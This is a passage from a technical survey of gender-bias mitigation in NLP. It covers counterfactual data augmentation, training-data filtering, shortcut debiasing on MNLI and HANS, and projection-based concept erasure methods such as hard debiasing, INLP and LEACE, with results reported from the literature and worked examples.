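where the product runs over every link of type ℓ between a word i and a word j. The factor ψ is large when the tags of two linked words go together, as when an adjective agrees with its noun. It comes from training on sentences with grammatical annotations. The factor φ is larger when a word keeps its old tag, so the program alters no more of the sentence than agreement requires.

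The program produced the right word form about 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, compared with sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. It had trouble with conjunctions. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may change "ingeniero" to the feminine but leave "escritor" masculine, because it doesn't link both nouns to the same person.

Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on Wikipedia text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, with and without the swapped sentences. They measured stereotyping by comparing the log-probability of a masculine phrase with that of its feminine counterpart. For "the good engineer" in Spanish, adding the swapped sentences reduced the difference from 3.7 to 2.0. Stereotyping fell by an average factor of 2.5 across the four languages, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Simple word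 swapping, by contrast, made the Spanish model less grammatical. It assigned a higher probability to "el ingeniera bueno", which mixes the genders, than to the correct "el ingeniero bueno".

### Abusive language, and borrowing a better dataset

Park, Shin and Fung (*Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, 2018) studied classifiers that labelled sentences like "You are a good woman" as sexist. The training set was about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist, which its creators had collected by searching for terms such as "feminazi". Words for women were common in the sexist tweets, and there were too few harmless tweets to offset them, so the classifiers treated "woman" itself as a sign of sexism.

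The original test set had the same skew and would have rewarded the same mistake. Park and colleagues therefore wrote templates such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" and filled them to make 576 pairs of sentences, half offensive and half not, that differed only in gender. They measured the false positive equality difference,

FPED = |FPR − FPR_male| + |FPR − FPR_female|

where FPR is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags. FNED is the equivalent for abusive sentences that it misses. They also reported AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random abusive sentence above a random harmless one, for which guessing gives 0.5.

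Besides gender swapping and debiased word vectors, they tried fine-tuning from a less biased dataset. The classifier first learned from 60,000 tweets labelled for abuse in general, which an earlier team had collected more systematically, and then from the sexist tweets. These are the results for a GRU, a network that reads a sentence word by word:

| Method | AUC, original tweets | AUC, templates | FNED | FPED |
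|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| Gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Swapping and debiased vectors | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| Fine-tuning from the larger dataset | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.241 | 0.181 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.081 | 0.059 |

Park and colleagues single out swapping with debiased vectors as the most effective combination because it cut the two differences by 98% and 89%. The resulting classifier treats sentences about men and women almost identically, but its AUC on the templates is only 0.667, so it is poor at recognising which of them are abusive. A classifier that flagged sentences at random would also have differences near zero. The version with all three methods has slightly larger differences but is far better at detecting abuse in the balanced sentences, so a moderator might well prefer it.

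The data partly explain this pattern. Swapping breaks the link between gender and the label but gives the classifier no new information about abuse. The larger dataset contains more kinds of abuse, but it doesn't remove the skew in the smaller one, and the classifier learns that skew in the last round of training.

### Objections to swapping

Every method so far depends on someone's list of gendered words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues criticise the lists, including their own. An earlier list paired "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word although English speakers now use it for anyone. Lists also miss spelling variants such as "mum" and "mom". Adding names greatly improves coverage. Some researchers have replaced the list with a language model trained to rewrite sentences, but that model has its own biases, which are harder to inspect than a list.

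Some swaps produce nonsense. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) repeats an example from Sun and colleagues, in which a sentence about a woman having hot flashes because of menopause becomes one about a man. A developer can exempt sentences that contain words like "menopause" or "uterus", but that requires another word list. A few such sentences in a large corpus may do little harm, but there is evidence that swapped text as a whole can make a model worse at language. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT on swapped news commentary. Its StereoSet stereotype score improved slightly, from 59.95 to 58.55, but its language modelling score dropped from 79.87 to 68.41, and the combined icat score fell.

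To fix this, they have a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rephrase each swapped sentence with more context so that it reads more like natural writing. They then measure how uncertain the smaller model is about the meaning of each new sentence and discard the most uncertain 30%. After fine-tuning on the remaining sentences, BERT scored 57.75 for stereotypes and 78.67 for language modelling, which recovered most of the loss. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. The stereotype scores were still well above 50, so the better text mainly improved fluency.

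A deeper objection is that swapping treats groups as interchangeable. "The first woman to sit on the court" becomes "the first man to sit on the court", which is grammatical but loses the historical point of the sentence. Pairs of words also leave out people who are neither men nor women. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) adds training sentences with singular "they", so that grammar-correction software makes fewer biased corrections to it. That deals with one missing pronoun and could be extended to others. For race or religion, it isn't clear which words to swap. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest extending name swapping to race but expect the names to be difficult to pair.

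### Bias from the first round of training

When developers fine-tune a model on a balanced set of secretary sentences, it has already been trained on billions of words and may have learned the bias from them. Zhao and colleagues encountered a small-scale version of this problem. A 5.9-point gap remained after swapping, partly because their system used word vectors trained on other text. Developers could edit the original training text instead, but this has been too expensive for most researchers to try.

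*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reduces the computing needed to study debiasing by using a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. One training run took about 30 hours of computing on a graphics processor, compared with over 500 for BERT. Several existing debiasing methods produced closely correlated changes in bias and performance across the two models (0.98), so the small model is a reasonable stand-in for BERT, if not for a modern chatbot.

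One study applied counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) before training, which enlarged the corpus by 59%. To isolate the effect of balancing gender, it also trained a model on a corpus enlarged by duplicating the same number of random sentences. Both models learned some aspects of language more slowly at first. The model trained on the balanced corpus became clearly less biased, whereas duplication alone had only a small effect. This is one of the most direct tests of CDA's assumption that bias lies in the training examples, and the result supports it. A trained rewriting program that randomly changed references to gender and race reduced bias more than CDA did and slightly improved performance.

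Filtering removes examples instead of adding them. Trhlik and colleagues deleted the 3.4% of sentences that automatic classifiers marked as toxic or hateful. Bias fell significantly and performance fell a little. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences lowered performance as much but reduced bias less. When they had a large model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, bias hardly fell, possibly because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases. They measured bias in every case by averaging CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, because their models were too small to handle most real tasks. It is unknown whether filtering would also reduce bias in a hiring tool.

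Filters can also harm the people they are meant to protect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filtering strategies on samples from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The filters had a systematic negative effect on women, and they differed widely in the kinds of harmful content they removed. This is consistent with the toxicity experiment, because a filter that removes abuse can reduce some of a model's stereotypes while also reducing the amount of text about women in the corpus.

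A more targeted approach examines how a text portrays the people it mentions. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao et al., 2025) presents a pipeline for Common Crawl that finds mentions of demographic groups and classifies the language about each as positive or negative. A developer can use these labels to rebalance the portrayal of a group, whereas a toxicity filter only detects whether a passage is offensive.

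### Shortcuts that nobody can swap

Swapping words often can't remove dataset bias, because there is no particular word to swap. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. A model can learn this pattern and conclude that "the mouse caught the cat" follows from "the cat caught the mouse". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS test, which is built from examples where such rules of thumb fail. Models trained on MNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on it.

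A developer could write new training pairs that break the pattern. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, instead kept the data and changed how much the main model learns from each example. They first trained a deliberately weak model that could use only the shortcut. For MNLI, this was a simple classifier that used a few measures of word overlap, such as the percentage of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. If this model gets an example right with confidence, the shortcut is enough to solve it.

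The weak model's predictions can then serve in either of two ways. Reweighting multiplies the main model's loss by 1 − b, where b is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct answer. A product of experts combines the predictions of both models during training:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p and b are the full lists of probabilities from the main and weak models. The formula amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each answer and rescaling the results to add up to one. Training adjusts only the main model, and developers discard the weak one afterwards.

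Suppose there are two possible answers, "follows" and "doesn't follow", and the main model still gives each a probability of 0.5. The weak model gives "follows" a probability of 0.9 because the overlap is high. The combined prediction is then also 0.9 for "follows" and 0.1 for "doesn't follow". The table shows the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer.

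| Correct answer | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows (shortcut works) | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Doesn't follow (shortcut fails) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 2.30 |

Ordinary training treats the two examples alike. Under either of the other methods, the pair that the shortcut already solves contributes little to the main model's training, and the cat-and-mouse pair contributes much more. When the two models' predictions are multiplied, the main model has to give "doesn't follow" a probability of 0.9 just to make the two labels equally likely in the combined prediction.

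Multiplying the predictions is justified only under a condition. Write s for the shortcut, r for everything else in the example and c for the answer. If s and r are independent once one knows c, then

p(c | s, r) ∝ p(c | r) · p(c | s) / p(c)

and the main model can take the role of p(c | r), the prediction without the shortcut. Clark and colleagues leave out p(c), which makes no difference on MNLI because its answers are equally common. To see what happens when independence fails, they planted an artificial clue in MNLI along with a second feature that indicated whether the clue was reliable. The main model learned to cancel the weak model's prediction. It gave the answer indicated by a random clue a probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given about 33%. In effect it had acquired the opposite bias. A variant that learns how far to trust the weak model on each example solved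 the problem there, but brought BERT only from 62.4% to 64.0% on HANS.

Both methods require someone to have noticed the shortcut. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) introduces a method that doesn't. Neural networks tend to learn superficial patterns first. When Utama and colleagues planted an artificial clue in MNLI, BERT soon scored 100% on test examples where the clue was right and nearly 0% where it was wrong. They therefore trained a copy of BERT on only 2,000 of the 392,000 examples and used this weak model's confident correct answers to identify the pairs that a shortcut might solve.

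| Training of BERT | Weak model | HANS accuracy (%) | MNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Clark and colleagues) | None | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| Reweighting | Word-overlap features | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Product of experts | Word-overlap features | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| Ordinary (Utama and colleagues) | None | 61.5 | 84.5 |
| Reweighting | BERT, 2,000 examples | 68.6 | 81.4 |
| Product of experts | BERT, 2,000 examples | 68.5 | 80.7 |

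Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so these improvements are real but partial, and Clark and colleagues warn that scores varied a lot between runs. A better score also doesn't show that the model has lost information about word overlap. The automatic weak model works about as well on HANS as the hand-built one but reduces accuracy more on ordinary MNLI examples.

That drawback points to a further assumption, that the weak model captures the bias and little else. The overlap classifier meets it fairly well because its inputs contain hardly anything but overlap. A small copy of BERT can learn other things. Utama and colleagues trained ten of them and found that they were right on 79–85% of the examples that overlap could solve, but also on 56–59% of those that it couldn't, where guessing among MNLI's three answers would give about 33%. They conclude that the weak models pick up several biases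 at once. Some of those correct answers could just as well reflect a basic grasp of the task, in which case the method would steer the main model away from examples it should learn from.

Results on paraphrases show a similar trade-off. Utama and colleagues trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions and tested it on PAWS, a set of pairs with nearly identical wording. Reweighting with the automatic weak model raised its F1 score on pairs that were not paraphrases from 17.6 to 69.9, but lowered it on true paraphrases from 48.7 to 43.7. To limit such losses, they gradually increased the weight of the down-weighted examples during training. A modest increase recovered some of the lost accuracy, but when they restored the weights fully by the end of training, BERT's performance on the difficult pairs fell back to its original level.

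## What if the bias lies in the vectors that represent words and sentences?

Projection methods change a system's pretrained word vectors, which stay the same when only its training examples are balanced. These methods assume that a protected attribute occupies only a few directions in the vector space, and that removing those directions therefore removes the bias. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) calls this the linear bias subspace hypothesis.

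A direction here is a weighted combination of a vector's coordinates. A fixed combination that rises steadily from masculine words to feminine ones is a gender direction, even if none of the vector's 300 coordinates corresponds to gender on its own. A word's dot product with that direction measures how gendered the word is.

### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues introduced the best-known projection method in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). In the vectors they used, which were trained on Google News, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", but also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They wanted to keep the first relation and remove the second.

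Their method, hard debiasing, begins by finding the gender direction. It uses ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". The differences within the pairs are not quite parallel, partly because words have other uses ("man" can be a verb or an exclamation), so the method looks for the direction they have most in common. Write Dᵢ for a pair and μᵢ for the average of its two vectors. Then compute the matrix

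C = Σᵢ Σ_w∈Dᵢ (w − μᵢ)(w − μᵢ)ᵀ / |Dᵢ|

and take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to length 1. This is principal component analysis (PCA), and the result is the gender direction g. It accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences.

The next step, neutralising, removes g from every word that isn't gendered by definition:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The division restores the vector to length 1. To decide which words to leave unchanged, Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to help pick 218 gendered words, then trained a classifier to find more. This gave 6,449 gendered words in a vocabulary of three million.

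The last step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in gender. If μ is the average of a pair, ν is μ without its gender component, and the subscript g marks the component along the gender direction, each word in the pair becomes

w′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖

Suppose, for example, that vectors have three coordinates and that "she" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "he" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Their difference lies along the first coordinate, so g = (1, 0, 0). Let "nurse" be (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Its dot product is 0.77 with "she" and −0.19 with "he". Neutralising "nurse" sets its first coordinate to zero and rescales the rest, which gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). The dot product is now 0.36 with both pronouns.

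Now let "grandmother" be (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and "grandfather" (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The neutralised "nurse" is still closer to "grandmother", with a dot product of 0.77 compared with 0.48 for "grandfather", because the two words also differ in their non-gender coordinates. Equalising replaces those coordinates with their average and gives the words opposite gender components, so they become (0.65, 0.72, 0.24) and (−0.65, 0.72, 0.24). "Nurse" now has a dot product of 0.62 with each.

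American crowdworkers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% afterwards. Given "he is to doctor as she is to", the original vectors produced "nurse" and the new ones "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by no more than 0.4 points. Equalising loses some real distinctions, such as the verb sense of "grandfather" (to grandfather a regulation), which "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried a softer version that keeps more of the original distances, but it removed less bias.

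*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives conditions under which projection is certain to succeed. Two common kinds of word vector, GloVe and a form of word2vec, implicitly compress a table M that records how strongly words occur together. The paper counts a word w as unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if its entries for the two are equal. Each entry is a dot product, so the entries match when w is at right angles to the difference between "man" and "woman", which is what projection achieves. The proof requires that the vectors reproduce M exactly, that the developer remove every direction spanned by the pair differences, and that the vectors not be rescaled first. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed only the main direction and did rescale. Even when the conditions are met, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs, so a word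 that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policeman" over "policewoman".

### From words to sentences

A sentence encoder such as BERT computes a new vector for every sentence, so there is no fixed list of vectors to edit. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, extended hard debiasing to this case with a method known as SentenceDebias. They started with pairs such as "man" and "woman", and found sentences containing these words in Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts, television dialogue and spoken video reviews. Swapping the words gave pairs of sentences that differed only in gender. They passed both versions through the encoder, applied PCA to find the main gender directions v₁ to v_k, and subtracted them from the vector h of any new sentence:

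h′ = h − Σⱼ (h·vⱼ)vⱼ

An implementer should centre the vectors within each pair before applying PCA, as hard debiasing does. The paper's main equation instead subtracts each gender's mean from that gender's sentences, which would cancel the average difference between male and female sentences, although the pseudocode indexes the mean differently.

On six gender tests from SEAT, SentenceDebias lowered BERT's average absolute effect size from 0.354 to 0.256. Using simple frames like "This is a man" in place of natural sentences gave 0.298. Averaging word vectors that had gone through hard debiasing gave 0.861, much worse than leaving BERT alone. Despite its lower average, SentenceDebias failed on some tests. On the test linking gendered names to career and family, the effect shrank from 0.477 to −0.096, but on the version with words such as "man" and "woman" it went from 0.108 to −0.437, a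 larger bias in the opposite direction.

Liang and colleagues skipped equalising, since nobody could list all the sentence pairs that need it. They also removed gender from every sentence, including sentences like "she gave birth to me", because they had no reliable way to identify the gender-neutral ones. Accuracy on a sentiment task fell from 92.7% to 89.1%. Fine-tuning BERT changes its vectors, so they had to re-estimate the gender directions for each task.

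### A coordinate reserved for gender

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) raises two objections to hard debiasing. If a classifier mistakes a gendered word for a neutral one, the error carries over into the debiased vectors, and removing gender altogether loses information that matters in fields such as medicine. The paper's alternative, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors that reserve one coordinate for gender and are meant to keep the others free of it. A developer can then keep or drop that coordinate.

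Training minimises the sum

J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

where J_G is the usual GloVe objective, which fits the vectors to the co-occurrence counts. J_D falls as the reserved coordinate moves apart for male words such as "father" and female words such as "mother". J_E penalises neutral words whose other coordinates point along the gender direction, which the program re-estimates from word pairs as training proceeds. The constants λ_d and λ_e, both 0.8 in the experiments, set the weight of the two additions.

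GN-GloVe separates gender definitions from gender stereotypes well. When Zhao and colleagues tested which of four word pairs best matched "he" and "she", the best match in GN-GloVe was a pair gendered by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress", 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% after hard debiasing and 80.2% in ordinary GloVe. For two pairs left out of GN-GloVe's training, the figures were 75%, 25% and 57.5%, though from only 40 questions. GN-GloVe removed less of the gender direction than hard debiasing did. The average projection of occupations onto that direction was 0.080 in GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing.

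*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out that GN-GloVe works only during training, so it cannot debias existing vectors. Sun and colleagues add that it is unclear whether either method would work for languages with grammatical gender.

### What the neighbours reveal

Both teams judged success mainly by how far words lie along the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender could still be recovered by other means. They took the two teams' published vectors, excluded words such as "mother" and "queen", and labelled the remaining words male or female by their position on the he–she direction before debiasing.

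They first used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the debiased vectors of the 500 most male and the 500 most female words into two clusters without using the gender labels. They then took the 5,000 most gendered words, trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 4,000. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male and correlated that count with the word's own original bias. They repeated this for a list of professions.

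| Test | Original vectors | Hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

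Guessing would score 50% on the first two tests. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three association tests from Caliskan and colleagues, using first names to represent gender. In both sets of debiased vectors, male and female names still differed significantly in their association with family versus career, arts versus mathematics, and arts versus science.

The geometry explains why so much survives. The similarity of two words w and v is the sum of a gender part and a part from every other direction:

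w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥

The dot product of two word vectors is the product of their components along the gender direction plus the dot product of what remains. Projection deletes only the first term, which is usually tiny. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that 327 occupations had an average absolute component of 0.08 along the gender direction, so for two typical occupations the deleted term is about 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.006. "Nurse" stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" because the three words appear in similar contexts, as words for jobs mostly done by women tend to.

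In the three-dimensional example, let "receptionist" be (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and "captain" (−0.6, 0.64, −0.48). Neutralising turns them into (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, −0.6). The similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist" falls only from 0.97 to 0.96, while that of "nurse" and "captain" is now 0. All three words have a gender component of zero, but the sign of the third coordinate still distinguishes the words that leaned female from the one that leaned male. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a résumé classifier could learn to favour men from such cues even if it never sees an applicant's gender.

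Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed the problem, which they called indirect bias. In their vectors, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. Hard debiasing moved "receptionist" down the list of words associated with "softball", but they reported only a few such examples. Gonen and Goldberg showed that the effect is general.

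Their tests don't measure how much of the remaining gender association is objectionable. The most female words in the hard-debiased set included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but the words in each pair should be close together because their meanings are related. The association tests also deserve less weight than the clustering, since Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that WEAT can overstate bias. By choosing the attribute words, they could make "door" score as significantly more male or significantly more female than "curtain". Still, these vectors are hard to call gender-neutral when a classifier can recover gender for 89% or 97% of unseen words.

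Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the words still cluster because Bolukbasi and colleagues used only a handful of word pairs. That may be part of the reason, but adding pairs like "policeman" and "policewoman" wouldn't necessarily capture the contexts that "nurse" shares with "receptionist", because the words in a gendered pair don't have to differ in those contexts.

### Removing whatever a classifier can find

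Instead of choosing the directions by hand, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had classifiers find them. Iterative Null-space Projection (INLP) first trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Such a classifier scores a vector x by its dot product with a list of weights w, so the developer can disable it by removing the direction w:

P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw)

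Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. For every x, w·(Px) = 0, so the classifier gives every projected vector the same score. Another classifier may still predict gender from a different direction. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group. The combined projection keeps only the directions that none of the classifiers used.

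We can add "architect" to the running example at (0, 0.6, −0.8). A classifier trained on the four neutralised occupations would find w = (0, 0, 1), and removing this direction stops the leak through the third coordinate. But "nurse" and "architect" both become (0, 0.6, 0), so the vectors no longer distinguish the two jobs. The loss is less drastic in real vectors, which have far more coordinates.

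After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The overlap between k-means clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%, and the three association tests were no longer significant. INLP therefore overcomes several of the problems Gonen and Goldberg found. It had much less effect on neighbours, where the correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and a small neural network could still recover gender 85.0% of the time. Adversarial training has often left protected attributes recoverable too.

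Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of directions. Removing ten directions learned by their method, INLP, cut a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting words' gender leaning to 54.4%, while removing ten taken from word pairs left it at 80.7%. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) instead found roughly one important gender direction, with the others no different from random ones. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second concerns how gendered word pairs differ, whereas INLP counts the directions that help predict the leaning of thousands of ordinary words.

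The number of directions INLP removes also depends on its procedure. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed a single direction, calculated from the average vectors of the two groups. This prevented linear classifiers from predicting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed words' nearest neighbours less. INLP did better on WEAT, so its extra rounds had some effect, but much of that effect came after linear classifiers could no longer predict gender.

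### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one direction can be enough. A linear predictor takes a vector x and outputs b + Wx, where b and W are learned. The paper proves that no such predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function (as the usual training losses are), if and only if all groups have the same average vector.

Half of the proof is short. For a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least as large as the loss on its average prediction. If the groups have the same average vector, a linear predictor's average output is the same for all of them. Predicting that average for everyone would give a loss at least as low, so using x does not improve on a constant prediction.

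The method, LEAst-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible. When there are two groups, and the overall covariance matrix Σ has an inverse, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where μ is the overall average and c the difference between the two group averages. Every vector moves parallel to c. The fraction sets the distance and takes account of correlations between coordinates, so a vector that looks strongly female moves further than one near the middle. An ordinary projection ignores those correlations and generally changes the vectors more.

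The guarantee is exact but narrow. Suppose the members of one group have the values −1, −1 and 2 on some coordinate, and everyone in the other group has 0. Both averages are 0, so the condition holds. Checking whether the value is zero still identifies the groups perfectly, because that rule isn't linear. Even a linear score can be informative when it is used to rank people. Ranking from the lowest value to the highest places a member of the first group ahead of a member of the second two times in three, an AUC of 0.67. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUC and also stresses that the guarantee applies to a dataset as a whole. Women's average could be higher than men's among nurses and lower among surgeons, with the two differences cancelling out.

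An experiment with short biographies suggests that this last gap matters. A classifier predicts each person's profession from BERT's representation of their biography. For each profession, bias is the difference between the share of women and the share of men in it whom the classifier identifies correctly. The overall score is the root mean square of these differences.

| BERT representation | Accuracy (%) | Gap between women and men |
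|---|---|---|
| Before INLP | 80.9 | 0.184 |
| After INLP | 75.2 | 0.095 |
| Before LEACE | 79.3 | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3 | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, profession classifier refitted | 78.1 | 0.158 |

LEACE removed more than half the gap but lowered accuracy by two points. Refitting the profession classifier to the edited vectors then brought most of the gap back, although no linear predictor could detect gender in the dataset as a whole. This was probably because gender was still detectable within professions. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained each INLP classifier on people from a single randomly chosen profession. The gap stayed low after they refitted the final classifier, but they used 300 INLP classifiers and lost nearly six points of accuracy.

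Removing an attribute lowers accuracy more when the attribute is closely tied to the task, because the directions that predict the attribute also predict the answer. Ravfogel and colleagues also predicted whether tweets were happy or sad, and varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English. When half of the happy tweets were in that dialect, INLP reduced accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% were, it cut the gap from 0.45 to 0.15 but also reduced accuracy from 84% to 67%.

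*LEACE* also tested whether large language models depend on linearly encoded information by removing part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of seven models. The error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. This supports the linear assumption for grammar, though gender stereotypes may fit it less well.

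### Non-linear removal

Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested the assumption by building a non-linear version of hard debiasing with kernels. These functions in effect map the vectors into a larger space, where a flat subspace can correspond to a curved surface in the original one. With five kernels and several combinations, the non-linear version did no better than the linear method on WEAT, stereotypes about professions or indirect bias. They concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias in word vectors.

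This is weaker support than it seems, because both versions derive gender from the same few word pairs and could miss the same things. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) also objects that Vargas and Cotterell extended a method whose effectiveness Gonen and Goldberg had already questioned. The neural network that recovered gender after INLP is direct evidence of non-linear traces, but a standard non-linear classifier of the type Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance on the same vectors. Whether an attribute appears to be gone can therefore depend on the probe.

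Later methods attack non-linear traces directly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network. If f(x) is the network's log-odds that x is female, and ∇f its gradient, the method moves each vector to

x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

which is approximately the nearest point where the network is undecided. Each vector moves in its own direction, so the method doesn't have to delete a whole dimension in every round. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, returned to projection but chose one that makes the groups' entire distributions match, instead of only their averages. In the example with −1, −1 and 2, it would have to remove the coordinate.

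Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) reported in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that non-linear classifiers could still recover the attribute that existing methods try to remove. Their method removes the attribute gradually, so a developer can see how much useful information is lost at each step. Less was lost with more capable models, whose representations keep different properties better separated.

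*LEACE* presents the conjecture that nobody can protect an attribute from every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hide gender as a cipher hides a message. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee for an autoencoder, a network that compresses each representation and rebuilds it without the attribute. The guarantee holds under stated conditions on the population, so it doesn't refute the conjecture. The same network can also rebuild a representation with a different value of the attribute, a method related to techniques that steer a chat model by changing its internal activations.

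### Keeping legitimate gender information

Stronger removal also erases more of the gender information that systems need. A medical system needs to associate pregnancy mostly with women, and a translation system has to distinguish "queen" from "king". *OSCaR* (2020) argues that projection can be both too weak, because it leaves some bias behind, and too aggressive, because it alters the link between "pregnant" and words such as "female" and "mother".

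OSCaR instead rotates the directions for two concepts, such as gender and occupation, until they are at right angles. Other vectors move less or not at all. OSCaR keeps the gender direction, so "mother" and "father" can still differ along it. The developer has to name each pair of concepts that should be independent, deciding, for example, that occupation should be unrelated to gender but that pregnancy need not be. This takes more work than deleting the gender direction, but it makes those judgments explicit.

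*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, which adds a different safeguard to linear removal. Like LEACE, it equalises the groups' averages, but it also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task's labels. That should help with the tweets, where removing dialect also removed much of what predicted the answer. But if the labels are skewed, the correlation it preserves may be part of the unfairness.

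### Blinding a system or teaching it to act fairly

Caliskan and colleagues object to the goal of debiasing embeddings because they think it removes information about the world, when the aim should be to make a system act fairly on the information it has. Bryson (2016), one of the three, wrote in a blog post that if the meaning of a word is how people use it, then all its associations are part of its meaning, including prejudices. On this account, "nurse" has no neutral meaning that a projection could separate from the stereotype. The association with women also reflects who works as a nurse, so removing it deprives the system of that information.

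Removing the association also doesn't provide a rule for how to treat people. In an earlier post, Bryson compared machines to children, who may pick up bias simply by learning a language but can be told by adults to regard every human being as equally important. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan, another of the three, concluded that developers should treat biases "as part of the language" and find an explicit way to decide what is acceptable.

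Gonen and Goldberg's results arguably strengthen this objection. A projection that hides the gender direction but leaves the neighbourhoods intact may keep a developer from seeing bias that a classifier can still use.

Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that biased vectors could provide useful statistics in some applications, but they recommend erring on the side of neutrality because software can amplify the stereotypes it learns. They also reject the suggestion that people should fix society instead of the vectors, because less biased software might help society a little.

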